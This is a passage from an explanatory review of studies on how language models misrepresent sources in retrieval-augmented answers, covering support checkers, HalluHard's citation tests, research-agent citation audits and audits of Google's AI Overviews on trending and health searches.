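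The disagreement with RAGTruth comes partly from what the researchers counted. Niu and colleagues marked every unsupported detail, including harmless ones in otherwise correct answers. Leung and colleagues looked only at wrong answers and gave each one a main error type. If models often add details without making the answer wrong, the first count will contain mostly additions and the second mostly misreadings, even for the same set of answers.

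*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) found that the same failure can appear as invention or as misreading, depending on the source. Perez gave 16 configurations of small open models a summary of facts about a neighbourhood, such as its population and the number of shops. Each was asked two ordinary questions, then a third containing an assumption that the summary refuted. A judge model, Claude Fable 5.1, then labelled each claim. Claims that misread the summary counted as "brief-false", and false or unsupported claims from outside it counted as hallucinations.

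In the Chicago case, the list of local businesses included no supermarket, but the user mentioned supermarkets within an easy walk. A model that agreed had to assert something that was not in the summary. Hallucinations made up 9–16% of claims in the two model families that agreed with the user, compared with at most 2.1% in the families that did not.

The Hanoi summary listed 7,131 residents in a small and very densely populated area, and the user assumed that hardly anyone lived there. Almost every model accepted this assumption, but hallucinations stayed near zero because the models based their claims on the summary. They described 7,131 residents as a low number. The summary also came with a general warning that resident counts can be very low in commercial districts, which models presented as a finding about this neighbourhood. For six of the 16 configurations, at least half of the claims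 in reply to this question were misreadings of the summary.

A test for invented facts alone would have passed most of the Hanoi answers. The boundary between misreading and hallucination is not firm, though. Perez compared the judge model's labels with a human's on 2,203 claims, and they agreed on 85%. In 44 cases where a model had endorsed the false assumption, the human labeled the error a misreading and the judge model labeled it a hallucination. The largest models tested had only 14 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form, so leading commercial systems may make these errors at different rates.

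### What a single score counts

Public leaderboards usually reduce all of this to one number per model. In FACTS Grounding, a test from Google DeepMind, a model receives a long document and a request. Judge models check whether the answer addresses the request and whether the document supports everything in the answer. The score is the share of answers that pass both checks. Without the first check, a model could score well with short, evasive answers. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard on which models summarise documents. Vectara's own detection model flags summaries that contain anything the document does not support, and the leaderboard's main figure is the share of summaries flagged.

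A high score on FACTS Grounding and a low hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard both indicate that a model mostly keeps to its source. Neither headline figure separates contradictions from harmless additions, so a model's score may improve because it has stopped inventing details, even if it misreads the source as often as before. The two figures are also not interchangeable, because summarizing doesn't require the model to find the answer to a question, and a long document offers more chances for error than a short one.

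Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, make a similar argument about the programs that detect such errors. A detector's score depends on which answers the testers collected, which errors they labelled, and whether they labelled whole answers, single claims or stretches of text. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the unit and the scoring formula.

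A good test score also doesn't guarantee that a particular product will be accurate. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a field test of a Korean financial service that used RAG. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 answers for some kind of error. Experts closely examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If the other flagged answers had hallucinations at the same rate, about 22% of all answers would be affected. The flagged answers included failures that a benchmark with a fixed text would not produce, such as reliance on outdated documents.

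### How a support checker works

A company that cannot stop its model from misreporting sources can try to catch the errors before users read them. A typical support checker splits the answer into atomic claims, finds the parts of the source that bear on each claim, and estimates how likely the source is to support it. The checker flags any claim whose estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

Some checkers use a natural language inference model, which estimates the probabilities that the source entails a claim, contradicts it, or does neither (a "neutral" verdict). *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) treats a neutral verdict as a lack of evidence rather than evidence against the claim. When the verdict is neutral, the method gives more weight to other signals, such as how confidently the answering model wrote the words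 and whether it repeats the claim when asked again. On RAGTruth answers from three small models, a reviewer who checked the 20% of word pairs that the method ranked as riskiest would find 60% of the faulty pairs.

Other checkers simply ask an LLM. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, showed an open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, the source and a claim, and compared the probabilities it gave to the words "Yes" and "No":

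> P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The checker flagged a claim if P(support) was below 0.5. For instance, if the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "No" a probability of 0.6, P(support) would be 0.25 and the checker would flag the claim.

Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, tested seven detection methods on 6,461 texts with errors marked by humans. The collection covers six tasks, including summaries, translations and answers based on a given text, and about 41% of it comes from RAGTruth. The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of flagged words that the annotators had also marked, with recall, the share of marked words that the detector flagged:

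> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A version of Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth had the best overall score, 0.518, where a perfect detector would score 1. It scored 0.865 on RAGTruth's questions but only 0.323 on FaithBench, a collection of summaries by newer models. GPT-5-mini, prompted but not specially trained, scored 0.498 and was more consistent across tasks. Huang and Lane did not test the strongest current models as detectors, and those might do better.

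People also disagree about where an error starts and ends, so a score around 0.5 is less bad than it sounds. For 154 answers, Belikova and Rykov compared the errors each annotator marked with those marked by the majority of the other annotators. The average F1, based on overlapping characters, was 0.653. On the same collection, GPT-5-mini scored 0.642 in SHAM-Bench by a similar but not identical measure.

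### Is misrepresentation harder to filter out than invention?

An invented source is the easiest error to catch, because even a program that doesn't understand the text can check whether a cited court case or web page exists. This check can't catch misrepresentation, because the misrepresented source does exist.

It is less obvious whether contradictions are easier to detect than unsupported additions. A contradiction often resembles the source so closely that a detector takes it for a faithful statement. Kaman points out that "The fire was extinguished by the crew" can be false even if every word of it appears in the source, because the source may say that someone else put out the fire. In principle, though, contradictions should be easier to detect, since a sentence in the source proves the claim wrong, while confirming an addition requires establishing that nothing in the whole source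 supports it.

*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* shows how large this effect can be. Its detector hides each word of an answer, tries to recover it from the source, and flags the word if the best match is poor. On RAGTruth's questions and summaries, it found these shares of the faulty text:

| Type of error | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Baseless information | 75.8% | 82.9% |
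| Conflict | 15.8% | 18.3% |

In one of the missed conflicts, according to the source, a pharmacists' association opposed laws requiring or prohibiting members' participation in executions. According to the answer, the association had urged laws prohibiting participation. The detector matched "urged" to "oppose" with a score of 0.787, well above its threshold of 0.68, probably because the surrounding words were so similar.

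This detector relies on similarity, which makes it unusually bad at detecting conflicts, so its results don't generalize to all detectors. By contrast, *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) reports that a detector using a model's attention patterns found a significantly larger share of evident conflicts than of baseless information in RAGTruth's business descriptions. One possible reason is that structured data often contain an explicit "true" or "false" for the model to contradict. How hard conflicts are to detect therefore depends on the method and the kind of text.

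Huang and Lane offer evidence about a more general checker. GPT-5-mini flagged at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 faulty stretches in their collection. They then had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 it had missed entirely. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of these to mistakes by the human annotators, which would mean that GPT-5-mini genuinely missed only about 9% of the marked stretches. The genuine misses consisted of:

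| Type of miss | Share of all 2,524 misses |
|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation: a claim stronger or broader than the source supports | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution: a detail credited to the wrong person, passage or case | 7% |
| Subjective language, such as calling a restaurant "cozy" | 3% |

Overgeneralisation and misattribution both misrepresent the source, and together they outnumber the unsupported details and subjective language. That fits the idea that misrepresentation is harder to catch but doesn't prove it, because Huang and Lane do not report how many errors of each type the texts contained. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's labels by hand, and some of the texts came from models that predate modern LLMs.

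On this evidence, misrepresentation is clearly harder to filter out than an invented source, because detecting it requires reading the source and comparing meanings. It is probably also harder to catch than an unsupported addition when the answer stays close to the source's wording. The evidence on plain contradictions is mixed.

### What repair gains and loses

A system can generate several answers and discard those in which a checker finds errors. Niu and colleagues trained a detector on RAGTruth and used it to choose between an answer from Llama-2-7B and one from Mistral 7B. Choosing at random gave an error rate of 52.4%. Accepting only answers with no detected errors reduced the rate to 19.3%, but for 122 of the 450 prompts both answers had detected errors.

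Mulakkayala and colleagues tried to repair answers claim by claim. They took 916 RAGTruth answers that a trained detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims, of which a support checker classified 3,014 as unsupported. They then compared three repairs: deleting the claim, replacing it with a passage from the source, and having a smaller model rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system tried a simpler repair, with deletion as the last resort.

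In one case the source reported that a woman could face 15 years in prison, and the answer added that police had arrested her on 26 March. Deletion removed the whole sentence, including the part about prison, while the rewrite dropped only the date.

Three judge models from different families then labelled the original and repaired answers:

| | Faulty according to Qwen | Faulty according to Llama | Faulty according to Gemma | Claims kept |
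|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Deletion | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% | 62.0% |
| Replacement with source text | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% | 71.6% |
| Rewriting | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% | 79.3% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order. Deletion removed the most errors and lost the most content. The percentages are unreliable because human annotators had found errors in only 81% of the unrepaired answers, and the judges labelled as faulty 74% to 98% of the answers that humans considered clean. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not separate conflicts from baseless information, so their results don't show whether misrepresentation survives repair more often than invention does.

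Much of the lost content may have been sound. Where the researchers could compare the checker's decisions with the human annotations, the checker caught 86% of the faulty claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were faulty. The initial detector had flagged 176 answers in which the annotators had found no errors, and the repair process changed 83.5% of them. On average, deletion removed about a quarter of the text in these answers. Some of the changes may have been justified, because RAGTruth's annotators overlooked many errors.

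A repair can also replace one fault with another. An answer about a restaurant described its ambiance as classy and casual, which the checker judged unsupported. The system replaced this with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The source supported the new sentence, but it did not describe the ambiance. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were still useful.

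## Tests in which the model finds its own sources

A model that searches the web has to choose its sources as well as read them. It may cite a work that does not exist, or a real one that it has never opened. It is also harder to test, because the tester has to find each cited source before comparing it with the answer.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) scored reference failures separately from content-grounding failures. In a reference failure, the cited work does not exist or the citation has wrong details. In a content-grounding failure, the cited work does not support the claim. One model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". It cited the right paper with the right details, but that paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time, so the citation passed on reference and failed on content.

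Fan and colleagues tested two models, each with and without web search. Search removed most of the faulty references from both, but only one model became much less likely to cite a real work that did not support its claim.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the set Magesh and colleagues used to test legal research tools. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers had more than 1,000 citations, and the other half had between 5 and 30.

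Each conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question and then two follow-ups from a second LLM, which plays the user and reads the conversation before asking each one. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. The results therefore describe answers in which citations are required. Without the instruction, some models might have made claims without naming a source.

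Programming answers rarely cite anything, so Fan and colleagues checked them for invented software packages and functions instead. For the other three subjects, they built an automatic judge that works roughly like this:

1. An LLM picks out atomic claims from the answer, each with its citation.
2. The judge searches the web for the cited work, in up to five rounds, and can open full texts, including PDFs.
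3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the citation matches a real work and whether that work supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and checked five claims from each answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and subject.

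Under the instructions for legal claims, which resemble those for the other subjects, the judge passes a citation only if every detail in it is correct. A wrong year or page number counts as a reference failure, so the reference failure rate is higher than the rate of invented sources. The judge passes the content only if the cited work supports every part of the claim. If the reference fails, the content automatically fails too, because there is no confirmed source to compare it with.

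In *Prompt matters*, an earlier evaluation of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, a urological condition, reviewers sorted citations into four groups. One group was for links that led to a different source from the one named but where the linked page did contain the information. A reader who follows such a link still finds support for the claim, but HalluHard's rules, which don't separate out this case, would probably fail the citation on both counts.

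Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if either check fails, so their headline hallucination rates combine fabrication, misrepresentation and simple citation errors.

### How often people agree with the judge

Two postgraduate students independently checked more than 120 claims in ten answers to research questions. This took about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. Fan and colleagues compared the students' verdicts with those of the HalluHard judge and SAFE, an older automatic method that reads only the short extracts shown in search results.

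| | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Reading the full text helped with checking claims. SAFE rejected a claim about leptoquarks, a hypothetical type of particle, because the search extracts described the cited review article only in general terms. The HalluHard judge opened the article and found the passage that supported the claim.

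The judge wrongly rejected some items and wrongly accepted others. It failed one reference because the citation gave the pages as 637–644 instead of the publisher's 637–645. It also rejected a claim about Carol Dweck's work on learning that the students had accepted, because the answer had added sample questions for a physics class, such as "Can you draw a diagram?", which are not in the book. In a check of legal claims, the judge accepted a statement that a trademark ruling had set out a general test for puns. The human reviewer found that the ruling covered only the name "Fish-Fri" and that the model had extrapolated the general test from it. GPT-5-mini also tended to miss this kind of overgeneralisation when Huang and Lane tested it as a detector.

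In that legal check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of them on references and 86% on content. The reviewer saw the judge's verdicts before assessing them, which may have raised the agreement. Overall, the judge seems dependable on whether a citation is correct, but its verdicts on whether the work supports the claim differ from people's about one time in eight.

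### Real works that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues published separate failure rates for the research questions. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode on.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

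Search seems to have cut GPT-5.2's content failures by 22 percentage points. But a claim with a faulty reference normally counts as a content failure as well, so fixing references lowers both columns. To find how often a model cited a real work that did not support its claim, one has to take the reference failures out of the total:

> correct citation, unsupported claim = either failure − reference failure

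For GPT-5.2 without search, this gives 75.3 − 28.1 = 47.2%. The same subtraction for the other rows divides all the claims into three groups:

| Model | Faulty reference | Correct citation, unsupported claim | Neither failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

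The calculation assumes that the overall rates and the separate failure rates, which come from different tables in the paper, describe the same set of claims. Fan and colleagues don't state this, but the numbers are consistent with it. If nearly every reference failure is also a content failure, the share of claims with at least one of the two failures should be only slightly higher than the share with a content failure. In all four rows, the difference is 1.5 points or less.

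Almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from better references. The share of claims that cited a real work that didn't support them barely changed for GPT-5.2, from 47.2% to 46.2%, but halved for Opus 4.5.

Search may still have helped GPT-5.2 with content. The model cited many more works correctly with search, so it had more opportunities to misreport a real one. Among correctly cited claims, the unsupported share fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from about 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. If a reader confirms that GPT-5.2's source exists, there is still only about an even chance that it fully supports the sentence.

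Search also raised the share of failures in which the citation was correct but the claim was unsupported, from 63% to 88% for GPT-5.2 and from 54% to 76% for Opus 4.5. On these questions, a filter that removed every faulty reference would miss most of the failures that remained with search.

These shares depend on the judge's strict standard. They include both outright contradictions, such as the one about SimpleQA, and claims in which a single detail goes beyond the source. Fan and colleagues do not report how many of each there were. The judge's error rate matters most for Opus 4.5 with search. If the judge was mostly too strict when it disagreed with people, the true share could be well below 22.6%.

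### Papers the model could not open

Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs directly from the links they found. The judge could, and because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, it often checked claims against text the models had probably never seen.

Suppose a model finds a paper's title and abstract through a search, cites the paper correctly, and then adds a wrong detail about its method from memory. The model has filled a gap, as it might when a supplied passage lacks the answer, rather than misread the source. The remedy is to let the model open the paper, or to train it to say that it has read only the abstract. A model that reads the whole paper and then distorts it needs a different remedy.

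HalluHard cannot show how many of the content failures were guesses of this kind, so it is better evidence of what users receive than of how well models read their sources.

Claude Opus 4.5 misreported fewer sources than GPT-5.2, but this may be partly because it picked sources that were easier to report. It cited significantly more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap in content failures. An encyclopedia article is usually an ordinary web page that a model can open in full, and it covers its subject in general terms. Encyclopedia articles may suit someone who wants a general explanation, but they are less useful to a researcher who needs to know what a particular paper found.

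Without search, the models had to rely on memory for both the citation and the content. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models recall titles better than details because titles appear all over the web, while details often appear only in a paper's full text. That would explain why a model can name a real paper but misreport its contents.

A separate experiment with 350 short questions fits this explanation. Some questions were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. Models declined to answer more often when the work was invented, and gave wrong answers more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues think that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile. But the questions asked for facts such as a paper's authors or an artwork's date, so the experiment doesn't directly test how models report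 a paper's findings.

### Other subjects and longer conversations

The effect of search varied widely by subject. The table shows overall failure rates. The programming rate is the share of answers with at least one invented package, command or function, so it is not comparable with the others.

| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
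| GPT-5.2 with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Search did not help GPT-5.2 on legal questions. Closed PDFs probably don't explain this, since many court opinions are available as ordinary web pages. Some of the failures may come from the strict rules for legal citations, which require the right volume, page and paragraph. Fan and colleagues gave separate rates for references and content only for the research questions, so we can't tell from the legal results whether this is the case.

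Fan and colleagues made the questions difficult on purpose, so these rates are not estimates of the error rate in everyday searches. They point out that GPT-5 with web search had already reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, whose questions have short, undisputed answers. Both models in the table also date from late 2025.

Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions, but more reasoning did not always lower it further. Without search, the rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. For Opus 4.5, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. Models that reason for longer tend to write more detailed answers with more citations, and Fan and colleagues think the extra detail creates more chances for error.

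In the three subjects with citations, failures became more common as the conversation went on, partly because models repeat their own mistakes. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and used 34 of them again later. Opus 4.5 reused only 10 of its 256. Repetition on this scale can't explain the whole increase, and the follow-up questions may have been harder. In programming, failures became less common, apparently because later requests were narrower.

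A repeated mistake could be worse for a user than a new one, because someone who sees the same paper cited in three answers may take that as confirmation, although the model is only repeating its earlier answers. HalluHard had no human users, so it offers no evidence on whether people react this way.

### Research agents

Research agents, which companies often sell as "deep research", run many searches and combine the results into a long report with citations. In some of them, one model plans the work, several others search and take notes, and another writes the report. The last model may rely on the notes without reading the original pages.

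Dividing the work between note-takers and a writer adds steps at which a source can be misreported. A note-taker may misreport a web page and the writer may copy the error, or the writer may distort an accurate note or attach the wrong link. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method for finding which part of the system caused a mistake. Annotators compare a sentence from the finished report with the plan, the notes and a list of web addresses that the system has verified. They have to check the reference numbers carefully because each set of notes has its own list, so source 3 in one set may be a different page from source 3 in another. A writer model that confuses the two lists will credit a true statement to the wrong page.

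Such a comparison covers only the last stage. If the notes are wrong about a web page, a sentence can match them and still misreport the page. To catch that error, someone has to check the finished report against the original sources.

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025) checked the citations of research agents and AI search engines. They split each answer into statements and built two grids, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which listed sources support it. Comparing the grids separates misplaced citations from unsupported claims. If a statement cites source 2 but only source 5 supports it, the citation is wrong, but a reader willing to check the other listed sources could still confirm the statement. That isn't possible when none of the listed sources supports it.

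Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems, and large fractions of the statements had no support in any source the system had listed. Answers to debate questions were also often one-sided. Research agents were less overconfident than search engines but were still highly one-sided.

Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes two of them:

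- **DRBench** (Du and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 research tasks at PhD level and checks whether the page at each cited address supports the claim. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.
- **DRACO** (2026) uses 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, an AI search company, and grades the reports against rubrics. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas in the test.

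These figures can't be averaged or ranked, because the tests use different questions, systems and units. A rubric score of 65% does not mean 65% of the citations were sound. Claude's 94% in DRBench looks much better than the HalluHard result for Opus 4.5 with search, where about 76% of the correctly cited claims had full support. One possible reason is that DRBench checks the page behind a link, which the model may well have opened, while HalluHard checks the work the model names. HalluHard also used obscure subjects and counted partly supported claims as failures.

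DRACO's rubrics carry the heaviest penalties in medicine and law. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* treats this as consistent with its own finding that high-stakes subjects are the most vulnerable. But a heavy penalty mainly reflects how serious the graders considered an error, so it isn't evidence that systems make more errors in those subjects.

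The same paper notes that tests of research agents usually check whether a source supports a claim but not whether the cited address exists. An overall citation score can therefore hide how many failures came from nonexistent addresses. HalluHard's separate scores avoid this problem, at least for the research questions.

### Medical answers

SourceCheckup tested whether the sources LLMs cite in medical answers support the statements in those answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that SourceCheckup found answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. This agrees with HalluHard's results on medical guidelines, where search lowered the overall failure rate but left it at 29% for Opus 4.5 and 49% for GPT-5.2.

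*When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that a patient needs to know whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the patient's situation and for what they intend to do. A list of links helps only with the first, and not always reliably. The patient has to check the other two after already receiving a convenient answer, and doing so takes time, medical knowledge, and sometimes database access or a second language.

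Neither of HalluHard's scores measures whether a source suits the patient. If a parent asks about a drug's dose for a child, a model could cite a guideline for adults that fully supports the dose it states. The citation would pass both checks, but the parent could give the child the wrong dose.

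## Large audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google says its AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", a claim that Xu and colleagues set out to test. Google's reason is that a Gemini model writes each overview from web pages the search engine has found. Outsiders cannot see the text the model receives, but they can save overviews and compare them with the cited pages. Three teams reported large tests of this kind in 2026, with rates of unsupported statements ranging from 11% to more than 50%.

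### Trending searches

For 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States. Roughly half were about sport. An AI Overview appeared for 7,583 of all the searches (13.7%). Overviews were much more common for searches phrased as questions (64.7%) than for others (9.5%).

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into atomic claims. It then compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited and chose one of five labels. The examples come from the paper:

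| Label | Share of 98,020 claims | Claim in the overview | What the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same fact |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars were due to end around 10:30 p.m. | That finishing time for the 2025 ceremony, and the usual length |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another |
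| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon | The spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

Xu and colleagues count the Clear and Vague claims as supported, which leaves 11.0% unsupported (the three rounded shares add up to 11.1%). Omitted claims do not appear in the cited pages, so they are unsupported additions, while Incorrect claims contradict those pages. Additions outnumber contradictions by 6,840 to 2,609, or about 2.6 to 1. The researchers did not check whether the claims were true, so the claim that AXS was selling Coachella tickets may well be true.

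The rate of unsupported claims depends on how borderline cases are classified. The Oscars claim counts as supported although the finishing time on the cited page was for the previous year's ceremony. In an example the researchers wrote to instruct the model, a page that mentions only "hardware upgrades" gives vague support to a claim about a better camera. RAGTruth's annotators would probably have marked both as errors. Counting every Vague claim as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%. But an overview that gives one of two conflicting dates does agree with one of its sources, and leaving out the Ambiguous claims would lower the rate to 9.6%.

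The errors were unevenly spread across the overviews. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of the overviews that the team could check, and fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%.

Two people checked 100 of Grok's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They found no supported claim that Grok had wrongly labeled Incorrect or Omitted. But they compared each claim with the pages Grok had matched to it, so they may have missed support on a page Grok had overlooked. The check on Clear claims is also limited because it covered only 20 of nearly 83,000. If 5% of the Clear claims lacked support, the overall rate would rise by about four percentage points.

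The true rate could also be lower, because the team did not collect text from social media or YouTube, which together supplied about 14% of the citations. Of the Incorrect and Omitted claims, 59.9% were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is too generous, because the paper classifies a claim that one source contradicts and another supports as Ambiguous, which still counts as unsupported. Counting only the Omitted claims among them as supported gives a lower bound of about 6.7%.

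Live information caused a smaller distortion. Only 48% of claims about climate had support, mostly because people were searching for the weather. The overviews gave current temperatures from Google's own data, and the pages had changed by the time the team's software read them. This category had 128 overviews, too few to change the total much.

### Health questions

Health had the best result of the 19 topics in that audit, with 94.8% of claims supported, but this figure comes from just 74 overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) studied only health and found far more unsupported statements.

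The audit used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by physicians. The questions averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search, and some combined several messages from one conversation. When the researchers submitted the questions to Google in September 2026, 96.4% produced an AI Overview.

Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and compared it only with the pages cited for it. Their judge model was HallOumi, which the AI start-up Oumi built to check text against sources. Only half of the 24,060 statements were checkable:

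| Result | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by a page cited for it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Not supported by any page cited for it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual, but with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |
| No support found, but a cited page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |

HallOumi classified 47.1% of the 12,175 checkable statements as supported. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

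HallOumi was stricter than people. Two coders checked 100 statements by hand, and HallOumi recognised 76.1% of those they considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported (its specificity). A standard formula uses these two rates to correct the result:

> corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
>
> (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

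The corrected estimate is therefore that 56.7% of the checkable statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide mainly because the hand-checked sample was small. The two coders judged different statements, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed.

Overviews had no citations for 6.4% of the questions that the researchers classed as low-risk and 17.6% of the high-risk ones, such as those about possible emergencies. Among short questions, the figures were 4.3% and 7.5%.

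To measure accuracy, Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against the physicians' criteria for that question. Some criteria award points for things a good answer should include, and others deduct points for things it should avoid. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content rather than false statements. The physicians had written their criteria for chatbots, whose answers tend to be longer, and this may have lowered the overviews' scores.

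For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these overviews, 22.2% made at least one of the claims named for them.

A more general check missed many of these errors. When the criteria required only that an answer contain no false information, 93.4% of overviews passed. But among those that passed and had a named claim to avoid, 28% made that claim. A judge model seems to find an error more easily when told what to look for. The overviews did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% recommended care with suitable urgency.

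### Better citations did not mean better answers

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between how closely an overview kept to its sources and how accurate and complete it was. The rank correlation between the share of supported statements and the score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means the two measures are unrelated and 1 means they put the overviews in the same order. For short questions, the correlation was 0.06. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

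The researchers offer three possible explanations:

- **The sources may be poor guides.** If web pages are out of date or differ from medical consensus, an overview gains little accuracy by following them.
- **Gemini may answer mostly from its parametric knowledge.** The retrieved text would then add little, although Gemini may have trained on the same pages.
- **The citations may come after the answer.** This would be the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues tested for.

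Google's guide for website owners, *AI features and your website*, is relevant to the last of these explanations. According to the guide, Google's models find more supporting pages while generating a response, so some links may lead to pages that Gemini did not use for the sentence beside them. But the guide does not give the order of the steps, and a page found during generation could still shape the rest of the answer. Agnoli and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the three explanations, and that doing so would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

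The measures of grounding and accuracy may also have hidden a real link between the two. An overview had only about four checkable statements on average, and HallOumi disagreed with the human coders on 19 of 100, so the grounding score for any one overview is rough. The clinical score depends mostly on what an overview leaves out, and a short overview can match its sources perfectly while omitting most of what a physician would want.

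The comparison was also between whole overviews. Overviews with more unsupported statements did not score worse, but the unsupported statements may still have been false more often than the supported ones. To find out, physicians would have to check individual statements without knowing which ones had support.

If unsupported statements were as accurate as supported ones, bad citations would harm readers mainly by making answers harder to check.

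### The Oumi test

The New York Times commissioned another test from Oumi, the company behind HallOumi. Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA in October 2025, when AI Overviews used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the overviews' accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

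The results for support were much worse. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi was able to assess, about 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Another 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim. Of the 4,876 individual claims, 67% had support. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, so it could still contain a false detail elsewhere.

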